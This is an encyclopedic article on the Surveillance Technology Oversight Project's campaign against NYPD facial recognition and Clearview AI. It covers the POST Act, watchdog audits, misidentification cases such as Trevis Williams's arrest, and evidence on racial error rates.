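# The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's campaign against NYPD facial recognition and Clearview AI

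## S.T.O.P. and how the NYPD searches faces

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) is a New York privacy and civil rights group that wants a ban on police use of facial recognition. Its main opponent is the New York City Police Department (NYPD), which has used the technology since 2011. The software compares a photo of an unknown person with many stored photos and lists people who look similar. Detectives use these lists to look for suspects in robberies, burglaries, assaults and shootings, and to identify people who cannot give their names, such as someone with memory loss. S.T.O.P. considers these searches a threat to civil rights and accuses the NYPD of hiding how they work. The NYPD says that trained staff check every result and that it has never arrested anyone based on a result alone.

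Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer, founded S.T.O.P. in 2019 and led it as executive director. Michelle Dahl later succeeded him. The group started inside the Urban Justice Center, a New York nonprofit that houses legal and advocacy projects. Much of its work begins with public records. New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) lets anyone request government documents and sue if an agency refuses, and S.T.O.P. does both. One suit against the NYPD, which S.T.O.P. shared with the human rights organization Amnesty International, lasted five years and yielded thousands of records, according to Amnesty's press release *USA* (2025). The group also lobbies for bills, testifies before lawmakers, publishes research and trains residents in their rights.

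S.T.O.P. has called for a ban on facial recognition for almost as long as it has existed. In March 2020 the NYPD published a facial recognition policy, and Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban* reported that S.T.O.P. condemned it and asked for a statewide ban and mandatory reporting on the technology's effect on privacy. A city disclosure law followed within months, and it lets outsiders read in some detail how the police are supposed to search for a face.

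### From a photo to a lead

The current rules are in the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), which the department revised on February 4, 2026. It is an Impact and Use Policy, the public document that city law requires for a surveillance technology.

A search starts when a detective has a picture of someone whose name the detective does not know, often a frame from a camera near the scene. The detective submits the picture with a case or complaint number. The policy permits six purposes:

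- identifying someone when there is "a basis to believe" that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime
- identifying a missing person, a victim or a witness
- identifying a dead person
- identifying someone who is incapacitated or otherwise unable to identify themselves
- identifying an arrested person who lacks valid identification or seems to be using a false one
- averting an imminent threat to public health or safety

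No judge takes part. The NYPD does not seek court authorization, on the ground that it has lawfully obtained the images it analyzes.

The request goes to a facial recognition investigator, and only these specially trained employees have access to the software. The investigator confirms that the request fits a permitted purpose and chooses the image to search with, called the probe image. The policy sets no minimum sharpness or resolution, so the investigator decides whether a picture is good enough, and the detective can send more if none is. Staff may correct the brightness of a probe image, crop it or rotate it, but they may not alter it in a way that affects "biometric identifiers," the facial features that the software measures. Otherwise, the software would measure anything an editor added as part of the suspect's face.

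The software then compares the probe image with the gallery, which the NYPD calls its "photo repository." The gallery consists of arrest and parole photos of people charged with crimes. It leaves out photos from sealed arrests. New York courts generally seal a case that ends in dismissal or acquittal. Probe images are not added to the gallery, so a person does not become searchable because a detective once searched for them. The limited gallery protects people who have never been arrested, but it also means that the person in the probe image may not be in it. If they are not, any candidate the software produces is a false match.

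The NYPD lists the makers of its software as Idemia and Dataworks+, and gives "Clearview Data Systems" as another name for Dataworks+. That name could be confused with Clearview AI, a different company that sells searches of billions of photos copied from the internet. The policy does not mention Clearview AI.

The software produces a pool of candidates, and the investigator compares each one with the probe image by eye, looking at the ears, nose, mouth, chin, eyebrows, hairline, scars, tattoos and other features. The detective runs a background check on a possible match. Other facial recognition investigators then review the candidate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. When reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating. If no candidate passes review, the detective receives a report of negative results. If one does, the investigator attaches a "possible match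 report" to the case file, with the probe image and a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a warrant.

On paper, several people look at a face before it becomes a lead, but the NYPD describes this review unclearly. It uses "possible match candidate" both for the raw output of the software and for a person who has passed every stage of human review. The order of the steps is also unclear. In its account of the procedure, the NYPD has the detective run the background check before peer review. In a later passage on bias, it says that multiple reviewers examine a candidate before anyone gives the name to an investigator. If the first account is right, the detective may already be looking into a person whom the reviewers have not yet approved.

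### A lead, not probable cause

Under the NYPD's policy, a facial recognition match is a lead, and the detective must find "corroborating" evidence before making an arrest. A match alone does not justify a stop or establish probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires before police can arrest someone or obtain a warrant. In Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025), a department spokesperson said officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" facial recognition, which the spokesperson called an "important tool."

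That promise rules out an arrest on a match alone, but it does not rule out an arrest on a match plus one weak piece of further evidence, and the policy does not define corroboration. In the case that Amsterdam News reported, a witness had picked the man's photo from an array, a set of pictures that police show to a witness, and the case against him was later dismissed. An array is a poor independent check if the software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, since the witness may pick him for the same reason.

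The policy also restricts where and on whom the police may use the technology. The NYPD states that it does not perform real-time facial recognition and that its cameras, drones and body-worn cameras cannot do so. It does not use the technology to identify people in crowds or at political rallies. Officers do not routinely submit body-camera footage for facial recognition, but they may submit a still from it in some cases, such as when an officer witnesses a crime and the suspect gets away.

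Of these limits, the one on galleries has caused the most trouble. Staff may not compare a probe image with photos outside the arrest and parole gallery unless the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives and the Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism all approve. The officials may approve only for a specific case and for a reason they can articulate. The policy does not require them to publish how often they approve these comparisons.

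### The POST Act

The NYPD acquired its surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require, Aronczyk (2026) reported for NPR in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*. In 2020, the City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act to try to change that. S.T.O.P. campaigned for the bill as part of a coalition of civil liberties groups, and has described it as the first surveillance law the city had enacted since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

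The act covers any equipment, software or system that the NYPD operates, or has others operate, to collect, keep, process or share audio, video, location, biometric or similar information. For each one, the NYPD must publish an Impact and Use Policy on ten subjects, including what the technology can do, who may use it, whether officers need a court's permission, how long the department keeps the data and which outside agencies can get it. The public can comment on a draft before the NYPD issues the final version. The Inspector General for the NYPD, an office within the city's Department of Investigation, audits compliance.

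This law requires disclosure, but it does not ban any technology or require the NYPD to get permission before using one. The department can comply by describing its practices, whatever they are, so the law's value depends on how detailed the descriptions are.

Public comment had some effect on the first facial recognition policy that the NYPD issued under the act, in 2021. In the draft, the department stated that facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, although modern face-matching software is a clear example of machine learning. The department deleted the statement after commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term. It also added material on the gallery, human review and record retention to the final version.

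The Inspector General's first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), found that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" with the law but "provides minimal information" about how the NYPD uses the technology. More broadly, the audit found that the department had mostly restated its existing policies, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The auditors also objected that the NYPD had grouped related tools in single documents, which limits what the public can learn about each one, and they repeated this objection in a later report.

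S.T.O.P. interpreted the auditors' findings more harshly than the auditors did. In 2023, after the Inspector General's next annual report, S.T.O.P. announced that the office had found the NYPD in breach of the surveillance law, and pointed out that the department was rejecting more than 93% of the recommendations on how to comply fully. "Largely complied" and "breaks the law" can both be accurate, since a department can meet most of a law's requirements and still violate others. The rejection rate is the stronger part of S.T.O.P.'s case because it suggests that the department had little interest in doing more than the minimum. S.T.O.P. used it to argue for amendments to the act as well as for a ban.

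The City Council passed the amendments in 2025. Biometric Update's *Oversight measures passed to monitor NYPD surveillance tech expansion* describes a set of bills to regulate the department's surveillance tools, including facial recognition, drones and robots. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's Technology Committee, was among those who argued for them. One of the new laws, Local Law 56 of 2025, amended the POST Act, and the NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply.

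Even a fuller policy only describes what is supposed to happen. The POST Act's test of compliance does not establish whether detectives follow the written procedure.

### Where practice departed from the rules

At a City Council hearing in February 2025, Council Member Tiffany Cabán pressed NYPD Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber on whether the department had breached protocol in using surveillance technology. According to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025), Gerber distinguished computer security breaches from policy breaches, then acknowledged in general terms that the department had not always followed its policies perfectly. Cabán also told him that the facial recognition web page the NYPD had cited was out of date.

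That August, the Legal Aid Society, the city's largest public defender organization, whose lawyers see police files when they defend clients, made specific allegations in a letter to the Inspector General, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). It asked for an investigation. The NYPD's Facial Identification Section normally runs searches for detectives, but Legal Aid described cases in which that section found no match and the Intelligence Division then produced one. In its announcement of the letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) said that a covert unit within the division had used photos from outside the approved gallery, and that police had also relied on other city agencies "to do what the NYPD itself is barred from doing."

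If Legal Aid is right, this is a serious departure from the written procedure. A negative result is one of the procedure's main protections, because it means trained reviewers found nobody in the gallery who resembles the suspect closely enough. A second search in a wider pool of photos can produce a name anyway, and it raises the risk of error because a larger gallery contains more strangers who look like the person in the probe image. A reader of the 2026 policy would not know to ask about second searches, because the policy refers only to "facial recognition investigators," without identifying their units, and mentions the Intelligence Division's investigators only in connection with political activity.

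Legal Aid's evidence comes from a handful of cases that reached defense lawyers, so it cannot show how often officers bypass the rules. An auditor with access to the department's records is better placed to find out. The Inspector General examined the subject in a report published on November 17, 2026, which includes Legal Aid's letter.

The Inspector General again found that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act. But the office also identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Nadia Shihata, the commissioner of the Department of Investigation, said there was "room for the NYPD to strengthen transparency and control" of the technology.

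Her language is mild, but the gaps are in the parts of the procedure that matter most to the NYPD's defense. The department claims that trained investigators, their peers and a supervisor catch the software's errors before a name reaches a detective. Weak training makes the visual comparison less reliable, and weak oversight undermines the supervisor's approval. Poor records may do the most damage, because without good records neither an auditor nor a defense lawyer can tell whether the review took place.

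Legal Aid said the findings confirmed its view that the NYPD's use of facial recognition "disregards constitutional protections," which goes well beyond what Shihata said. An NYPD spokesperson said only that the department was reviewing the report. The Inspector General can recommend changes but cannot order the department to make them.

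## Police officers' use of Clearview AI

The NYPD's limit on galleries matters because officers have had access to a far larger gallery. Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photos from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and many other websites without permission. By January 2020 it claimed to have more than 3 billion photos. A user uploads a picture of a face, and the app returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may give the person's name or enough detail to find it. A Clearview search can therefore identify people who have never been arrested.

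Ordinary facial recognition searches go through trained investigators and a supervisor, but Clearview gave free trial accounts to individual officers, who could search from a phone without involving anyone else. In its welcome email, which the Legal Aid Society later published, Clearview advised new users to "search a lot," aim for 100 searches and refer their colleagues. In a disclaimer at the bottom, it warned that results were "indicative and not definitive" and that police must verify them.

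### The disclosures of 2020

Clearview was little known until The New York Times described its photo database in January 2020. Days later, BuzzFeed News checked the company's claim to have identified a man accused of leaving rice cookers made to look like bombs in a New York subway station. The NYPD said it had found him by searching its own arrest photos and that "there is no institutional relationship" with Clearview. Hoan Ton-That, the company's chief executive, replied that the department had been using the app on a demo basis for months.

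On January 23, the same day as the denial, the New York Post's *Cops in NYPD Using AI Tool That Matches Suspects' Photos* reported that several dozen officers were still using the app. According to the Post's sources, the NYPD's facial recognition unit had tested Clearview for 90 days but had not used it in investigations. The unit then turned the app down, partly because the company could not say who had access to the images that police uploaded. The officers still using it worked outside that unit.

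On February 27, BuzzFeed News published figures from internal Clearview records that a source had given it. More than 30 NYPD officers had accounts, and they had run more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organization in the records. The Illinois secretary of state's office was second, with nearly 9,000. The NYPD now said that it had no contract or agreement with Clearview, and that its established practices had neither authorized nor specifically prohibited such services.

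### The emails

Legal Aid filed a FOIL request in February 2020 and obtained the fuller record by suing the NYPD. Hendrix and Carter (2021) explained in *Emails between NYPD and Clearview AI obtained by FOIL request prompt questions* that, after the case was settled, a separate request by Rachel Richards put the emails on the public records site MuckRock.

In April 2021, BuzzFeed News reported on correspondence between Clearview and the NYPD from October 2018 to February 2020. According to the report, a Clearview founder wrote to an NYPD lieutenant in October 2018, and within days a deputy inspector told Ton-That that some officers were using the app daily. In December, the company signed a nondisclosure agreement with the department and a vendor contract for a formal trial lasting until March 6, 2019. The contract stated that the NYPD only wanted to learn about the product and was not guaranteeing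 a purchase. The department never signed a paid contract, but officers kept using free accounts until at least February 26, 2020.

The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Is Using Controversial Facial Recognition Software* reports that about 50 members of the department had access to Clearview AI or an account. The leaked company records show fewer, perhaps because Legal Aid also counted people who had access without their own account. Those who used the app or directed others to use it ranged from police officers to a deputy commissioner.

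Officers also used Clearview on real cases. One sent Ton-That pictures of three people suspected of a crime at an ATM. In April 2019, a month after the trial ended, a sergeant told him that her colleagues were still getting positive results, confirming them and making arrests. Her message is consistent with the NYPD's position that a match is only a lead, but not with the claim that the department had merely tested the software. Legal Aid pointed out that nobody knows whether defense lawyers in these cases learned how police had found their clients.

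Clearview's reports to the NYPD give daily figures for March 18 to April 4, 2019, after the trial had expired. Officers ran an average of 45 searches a day, and the average "hit rate" was 48%. A hit presumably meant the app returned at least one match, so the hit rate does not show how often the app identified the right person.

Personal phones made this use hard to supervise. In November 2019, a detective in the Grand Larceny Division who could not install apps on his department phone asked Clearview whether he could install its app on his own. Some officers did so although the department forbids it, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency*. The deputy inspector who had praised the app had already asked the company in December 2018 to log every search with a case number and the searcher's name, "to avoid misuse on our end." Clearview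 had no search history then but added one later.

The Internal Affairs Bureau, which investigates police misconduct, used the app on NYPD officers. The officers had been photographed drinking in uniform before another officer's funeral, according to the Legal Aid Society's *LAS Shines Light on NYPD's Reckless Facial Recognition Program*. An Internal Affairs detective asked for their names on behalf of the bureau's deputy commissioner, and the deputy inspector who received the request forwarded the picture, evidence from a confidential investigation, to Clearview's chief executive, Ton-That. The NYPD appears to have identified and suspended the officers, the Daily Dot reported.

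Hendrix and Carter also noticed that some of the officers had email addresses at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), although the NYPD says it does not share facial recognition information for immigration enforcement. The addresses are weak evidence of such sharing, because several of these detectives served on joint task forces with ICE's investigative branch, and one told Clearview that he mostly investigated child sexual abuse.

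### S.T.O.P.'s charge of a cover-up

S.T.O.P. publicized these findings, all of which came from journalists, and used them to demand a City Council vote on the POST Act, which had been pending for about three years. In a statement on January 23, 2020, that cited the BuzzFeed and Post articles, Albert Fox Cahn said that the NYPD had put "this terrifying technology in the hands of officers" and then "tried to mislead the public." After the leak of company records, S.T.O.P. accused the department of a cover-up in a statement on February 27, 2020, and Cahn asked how many times the department needed to lie before the Council and the mayor acted.

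The NYPD said it had given officers access during a trial and had no official tie to the company. The trial was free and ended without a purchase, and no contract was in force when the department made its first denial, so "no institutional relationship" was defensible, if narrow. In February 2020, the department made a broader denial, telling BuzzFeed News that it had no "contract, agreement, or relationship with Clearview AI, formally or informally." Officers were using the app that month. Dozens had accounts, and the company had been sending them usage reports, so this denial was false unless "relationship" excludes such contact.

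S.T.O.P. overstated its case too. Its February statement called the NYPD "a paying customer" and attributed this to BuzzFeed, but BuzzFeed's article did not report it. The emails released a year later suggest that the department was not paying. S.T.O.P. also said that the department had denied any use of Clearview, but the denials BuzzFeed quoted in January were about particular cases and an institutional relationship.

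The evidence establishes that the NYPD misled the public about its use of Clearview, but not that it did so intentionally, as a cover-up would require. None of the published emails shows what the officials who issued the denials knew. BuzzFeed found that several organizations in the leaked records had sincerely denied using Clearview, then discovered accounts when they asked their staff. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for the NYPD, because it had agreed to a formal trial and its facial recognition unit had taken part.

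### The March 2020 policy

Two weeks after the leak, the NYPD published a facial recognition policy, and S.T.O.P. responded by calling for a ban. The department told Biometric Update that it already had a policy, but that fast-changing technology made it important to update the rules, write them down and remind officers of them.

S.T.O.P. criticized the NYPD for only writing down what it already did. In the group's statement of March 13, 2020, Cahn called the policy "too little, too late" after a decade of unregulated use. S.T.O.P. objected that the NYPD would continue to use software with higher error rates for New Yorkers of color, edit probe images in Photoshop and search for people suspected of low-level offenses.

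S.T.O.P.'s criticism of those three practices had merit, but the policy did change the rules on Clearview. Weeks earlier, the department had said its practices did not prohibit such services. The new policy required a senior official's approval for searches outside the arrest and parole gallery. Forensic Magazine, in *NYPD Publishes First Facial Recognition Policy Amid Clearview AI Controversy*, interpreted this to mean that the NYPD was giving up Clearview's database. S.T.O.P.'s statement did not mention the restriction. New Jersey's attorney general had gone further in January, barring police across the state from using the app.

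### The fire marshal's search

Four years later, a detective benefited from a Clearview search anyway, according to a decision by Judge Valentina Morales of the Manhattan criminal court in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, published by FindLaw.

In April 2024, during a protest at Columbia University, someone allegedly threw an object at a pro-Israeli demonstrator. The NYPD's own software failed to identify a suspect, so the department posted his picture on Instagram. On June 3, a fire marshal with the New York City Fire Department (FDNY) emailed an NYPD detective. The marshal had run the picture "through our facial," meaning Clearview, and found a young man who had graduated from a suburban high school in 2022. His screenshots referred to as many as 335 results, and he did not explain in the emails how he chose this one.

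The detective watched a video of the graduation and found the name of Zuhdi Ahmed, a pro-Palestinian protester and student, about two hours after the first email. The marshal then pulled Ahmed's driver's license photo from state records, which the NYPD could not do without a warrant or subpoena. The police altered the length of Ahmed's neck in the photo and put the photo in an array, and the complainant picked him out. Prosecutors charged Ahmed with a felony hate crime, later reduced to a misdemeanor. Their only evidence tying him to the incident was the complainant's identification.

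Morales dismissed the case on June 17, 2025, because prosecutors had missed the deadline to be ready for trial. In New York, they must disclose the evidence to the defense before they can validly declare themselves ready. The prosecutors argued that the Fire Department's records were not theirs to disclose. Morales disagreed because fire marshals have police powers by law, and the marshal in this case had used them to help build the case. She found that prosecutors had made too little effort to get the records. They had also failed to disclose how the police altered the photo, and had been late with medical and disciplinary records. Their declarations of readiness were therefore invalid, and 187 days counted against them, four more than the law allowed.

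Morales wrote that the investigators' steps "clearly contravene official NYPD policy" on facial recognition. She did not rule that the Clearview search was illegal, or that it had led police to the wrong person. Ahmed's lawyer, Shane Ferro of Legal Aid, said the judge dismissed the case precisely because of questions about how police had identified Ahmed. This overstates the decision, although the missing Fire Department records were central to it.

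The judge also left open who started the search. Prosecutors said the marshal had acted on his own. But he had spoken to a detective by phone before his first email, and later told the detective not to hesitate to "reach out again," which suggested to Morales that the NYPD may have asked for help.

S.T.O.P. was again responding to facts that others had uncovered when Cahn told THE CITY, a local news site, in July 2025 that the NYPD was hiding its surveillance and breaking city law, and that the FDNY was "clearly being complicit." The decision supports the claim that department policy was broken, but Morales did not consider whether anyone had violated the POST Act. The NYPD referred THE CITY's questions to the FDNY, which said that approved fire marshals have access to Clearview and work closely with the police to investigate crimes. The FDNY has used the app since December 2022 and paid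 for it with federal Homeland Security grants, according to Amsterdam News.

The case also undercut what the NYPD had told the City Council. In February 2025 Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked whether the department used facial recognition from other agencies, such as the FDNY. Jason Savino, an NYPD official, answered "No" and said the department stayed "virtually exclusive" to its own technology, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of facial recognition technology from other agencies* (2025). Michael Gerber, a deputy commissioner, said that using outside technology required high-level authorization. Twelve days before the hearing, Morales had ruled against the prosecutors over the Fire Department's records. The two officials may not have known about the case, but if so, the department's controls had failed to bring it to their attention.

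The current policy keeps the rule on outside photos. The Legal Aid Society's letter to the Inspector General quoted the version in force when Ahmed was arrested, which limited the photos that could be compared, not who could run the software. Under that wording, a detective could not avoid the rule by having a fire marshal do the search, and Morales read the earlier text the same way.

The POST Act applies only to the NYPD, so no equivalent rule binds the Fire Department (FDNY). In July 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) sued under FOIL to obtain the FDNY's Clearview contract and facial recognition policies. A City Council bill introduced in February 2026 would make the FDNY and five other city agencies publish policies on their surveillance technology, as the police already must (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 690*, 2026).

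## Misidentification and racial bias

The Clearview dispute is about which photos the police may search. A separate dispute is about how often a search points to the wrong person, and whether that happens to some New Yorkers more than others.

S.T.O.P. set out its position in July 2021. Manis, Cahn and colleagues (2021), in *Scan City*, the group's research report on a decade of NYPD facial recognition, made three separate claims:

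- The software makes more mistakes on people of color, women, the young and the elderly.
- Police practice turns those mistakes into arrests.
- Searches fall more heavily on Black and Latino New Yorkers even when the software is right, because police stop and arrest them at higher rates.

Better software would fix only the mistakes. The report contains few measurements by S.T.O.P. itself and relies on evidence from government tests, academic studies, journalists and a research center at Georgetown Law.

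### Error rates by group

In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that evaluates face-matching software, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. In tests of whether two photos showed the same person, the software produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often 10 to 100 times as many, depending on the algorithm.

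S.T.O.P. cited the top of that range, but NYPD searches compare one photo with a whole gallery, which is a different task. NIST also tested that task, using 1.6 million FBI mugshots, and found higher false match rates for African American women. Some algorithms did not have this problem, and those with the smallest gaps between groups were also among the most accurate. Manis and colleagues also reported NIST's result for Black women, and cited a 2018 study in which software misjudged the gender of almost 35% of dark-skinned women and less than 1% of light-skinned men. That study is weaker evidence about police searches, because guessing a person's gender is not the same as recognizing them.

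The gaps persist in newer software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the 2019 study's main author, gives figures for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in 2023. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of West Africans. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was about 1 in 72. The talk also gives results for gallery searches, where about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

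NIST measures false matches between pairs of high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to its *FRTE Demographics*, so poor photography does not explain these gaps. One possible cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. Bad lighting causes a different error, in which the software fails to recognize the right person. In a police search, this error leaves only innocent people on the list of candidates.

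The NYPD has publicly promoted its software's accuracy and denied that it is biased, according to S.T.O.P. (2021). The software has improved. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but a 2024 algorithm from Idemia, one of the NYPD's suppliers, matched them strongly. In NIST tests in 2023, the leading algorithms found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people, according to The New York Times (2025).

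That figure does not settle the dispute, because it describes searches for people who are in the database and does not show what the software returns when the person is absent. The test photos were also mugshots, while detectives often have a blurry frame from a security camera. Michael King, an expert who has advised federal law enforcement, told the Times that accuracy may drop significantly with such images. Grother showed that very low resolution can make the software rate two strangers as similar, so a bad picture can produce a high-scoring false match instead of no match.

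### An illustrative search

Even with a very low false match rate, a search of a large gallery returns lookalikes. The numbers in this example are invented, but the gallery size is plausible. According to Manis and colleagues, documents that Georgetown researchers obtained described an NYPD system with more than 2 million records.

Suppose the gallery contains 3 million people, and the man in the probe image is not one of them. The software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the false match rate:

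3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000, or about 95%.

If the software were ten times as likely to confuse two people of this man's race and sex, and 1 million people in the gallery belonged to that group, they alone would produce about 10 false matches. The harm to a group therefore depends on both the number of its members in the gallery and the software.

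This calculation does not fit every system. Operators can require a higher similarity score for a match, and Grother noted that some algorithms keep the number of false matches roughly constant as the gallery grows. But police investigators often ask for a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, and a human then has to reject the wrong ones.

### From a lookalike to a suspect

The NYPD relies on trained reviewers to do this. But comparing strangers' faces is hard, and Grother concluded that software is far better at it than people, especially people who are untrained, tired or rushed. He cited a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which some specialists scored perfectly but accuracy varied widely within each group. Reviewers also see the hardest cases, because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the suspect.

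S.T.O.P. argued that the police made matters worse by altering probe images. Manis and colleagues relied on 2019 Georgetown research that found NYPD staff had pasted features from other people's mugshots onto unclear faces. In one case, officers thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. This criticism is now partly out of date because the NYPD banned celebrity lookalikes in 2020 and its current policy forbids edits that affect the features the software measures.

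Another of S.T.O.P.'s examples concerns how police follow up on a facial recognition search. In 2018, police were looking for a man who had stolen socks from a T.J. Maxx store, allegedly while brandishing a box cutter. They ran the store's security footage through facial recognition, texted a single photo of the result to a security guard and asked whether this was the person. The man they arrested said he had been in a delivery room while his wife was in labor, and he had photos of himself at the hospital. Prosecutors still refused to drop the case. New York Magazine reported the story in 2019, based on an account by the man's lawyer, Kaitlin Jackson of the Bronx Defenders.

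### The arrest of Trevis Williams

The best-documented case in New York began on February 10, 2025. A woman cleaning a building on East 17th Street in Manhattan saw in a hallway mirror that a man behind her was exposing himself. She recognized him as an Amazon worker who delivered packages in the area, and described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds.

Police took a still from surveillance video and requested a facial recognition search. The NYPD's Facial Identification Section found no match, according to the Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match, which police records show came from the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division. Legal Aid does not know how that unit found a candidate.

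The candidate was Trevis Williams, a 36-year-old Black man who, like the suspect, had braids and a thick beard. He was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. The police had photographed him a week before the incident, when they arrested him for misdemeanor assault after a fight. That case was dismissed in March.

The search report warned that Williams was only a "possible match" and that the result was not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then put his photo in an array alongside photos of five other Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. The woman picked Williams, and a detective wrote, "Confident it is him."

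On April 21, police caught Williams entering the subway through an exit gate and discovered he was wanted for questioning. Shown pictures of the suspect, he said, "That's not me, man." He told detectives he had been working with autistic adults in Connecticut at the time of the crime and urged them to check his employment records. They charged him the next day, and he spent more than two days in jail.

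His lawyers' analysis of his phone records placed him about 12 miles away, in Brooklyn, at the time of the crime. The case was dismissed in July, before they had to present the analysis in court. Police did not contact Amazon to ask who had been delivering to the building, although the company told the Times that it would have cooperated. The NYPD has closed the case without finding the right man.

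### The NYPD's answer

Brad Weekes, an NYPD spokesman, repeated to The New York Times that the department never makes an arrest on a match alone. He said the woman's identification had established probable cause in this case. Police had also considered Williams's answers and his work history at Amazon. Weekes called it "factually inaccurate" to say the NYPD had made false arrests based on the technology.

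This answer describes the procedure correctly, but the woman's identification was not independent evidence, because detectives had built the photo array around the software's candidate. Karen Newirth, a lawyer who specializes in eyewitness identification, told the Times that combining facial recognition with fallible witnesses "compounds the problem." Williams's work history was also weak evidence. He had worked in an Amazon warehouse during the pandemic, but he told police that he only started delivering packages on April 1, seven weeks after the crime.

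Police in Detroit and Indiana must find further evidence, such as fingerprints or phone data, before putting a facial recognition candidate in a lineup. The NYPD has no such rule. If it had, detectives would have needed to connect Williams to the building before showing his photo to the witness, and might have ruled him out by his height alone.

Legal Aid says it knows of multiple false arrests that followed facial recognition matches and fears they are "only the tip of the iceberg." In one 2022 case, police accused a man of attempted murder, and he spent more than a month in custody before proving he had been elsewhere. Nationally, the ACLU has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving the technology, including Williams's. These counts are minimums because they include only cases that lawyers or journalists learned about.

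S.T.O.P. used the Williams case, which it did not uncover, to renew its call for a ban. It said nobody knew how many others police had wrongly accused. It added that facial recognition is dangerous "when it's accurate" too, because police can use it against protesters, immigrants and people seeking abortions.

### Unequal exposure

Even if the software made no mistakes, police could use it more on some communities than on others. Manis and colleagues described one way this happens. Police stop Black and Latino drivers more often than white drivers, search them more often after a stop and arrest them more often after that. Each arrest can add a photo to the gallery, so the person can come up in later searches. The NYPD had also added thousands of arrest photos of children and teenagers, whose faces the software recognizes less reliably as they grow up.

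The mechanism is plausible. Williams, for example, was added to the gallery just before the search because of an arrest that led to no conviction. But the figures on traffic stops are national, and the report does not give the racial makeup of the NYPD's gallery. Removing photos from sealed arrests should also reduce the effect over time.

Volunteers for Amnesty International and its partners examined street-level photos of New York intersections and marked the cameras they could see. By June 2021 they had found more than 15,000 in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. Researchers then compared the cameras' locations with police data on stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping pedestrians and searching some of them, and with data on who lived in each area.

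In February 2022, Amnesty International reported that people in areas with more stop-and-frisk were more exposed to cameras whose footage police could use for facial recognition. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a larger share of non-white residents had more cameras. *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, the website that presents the findings, concludes that the NYPD's surveillance disproportionately threatens non-white New Yorkers.

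The study supports a claim about exposure, but the number of cameras is an indirect measure of facial recognition use. The NYPD says it does not scan faces in real time, so a camera contributes to a search only if a detective obtains its footage and submits an image. Many cameras may never supply an image for a search, and some of the images searched come from phones or social media. Camera density may also reflect shops, traffic or reported crime, and comparing neighborhoods cannot show why police put cameras there.

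A direct test would count searches by neighborhood and by the race of the people police investigated as a result. Amnesty International says the NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, half of them in 2019, but that in most cases the public does not know where, when or why. The NYPD rejected requests from Amnesty and its partners for more information about how widely it used the technology, then rejected their appeal.

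### S.T.O.P.'s lawsuit over accuracy records

S.T.O.P. had already sued the NYPD in 2020 for documents about facial recognition use around Times Square, after the department said S.T.O.P.'s request did not reasonably describe the records it wanted. According to The Daily Dot's *NYPD sued for refusing to disclose records about facial recognition use*, S.T.O.P. had responded with a list of 27 categories of documents, and the NYPD rejected its appeal in less than a day.

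A second lawsuit concerned accuracy and bias. In late 2020, S.T.O.P. filed a FOIL request for records about the software and the NYPD's claim that it was free of racial and gender bias, but the department refused to produce them. S.T.O.P. and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges filed an Article 78 proceeding, the usual way to challenge a New York agency's decision in court, on July 8, 2021, the same day S.T.O.P. published *Scan City*. Cahn said the NYPD advertised its software's accuracy but had no proof when asked for it.

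The lawsuit has not led the NYPD to publish an error rate, and its outcome is unclear. The department may not have an error rate. The Times reported in 2025 that the NYPD does not tally the technology's successes and failures. FOIL does not generally require an agency to create new records, so if the department never measured its errors, even a complete victory in court would not reveal them.

Manis and colleagues noted that a manager at DataWorks Plus, the software's supplier, had told the press that the company did not test for accuracy or bias. NIST's results cannot substitute for such testing, because they describe algorithms in controlled tests and do not cover the NYPD's images, its gallery or the people who review its matches.

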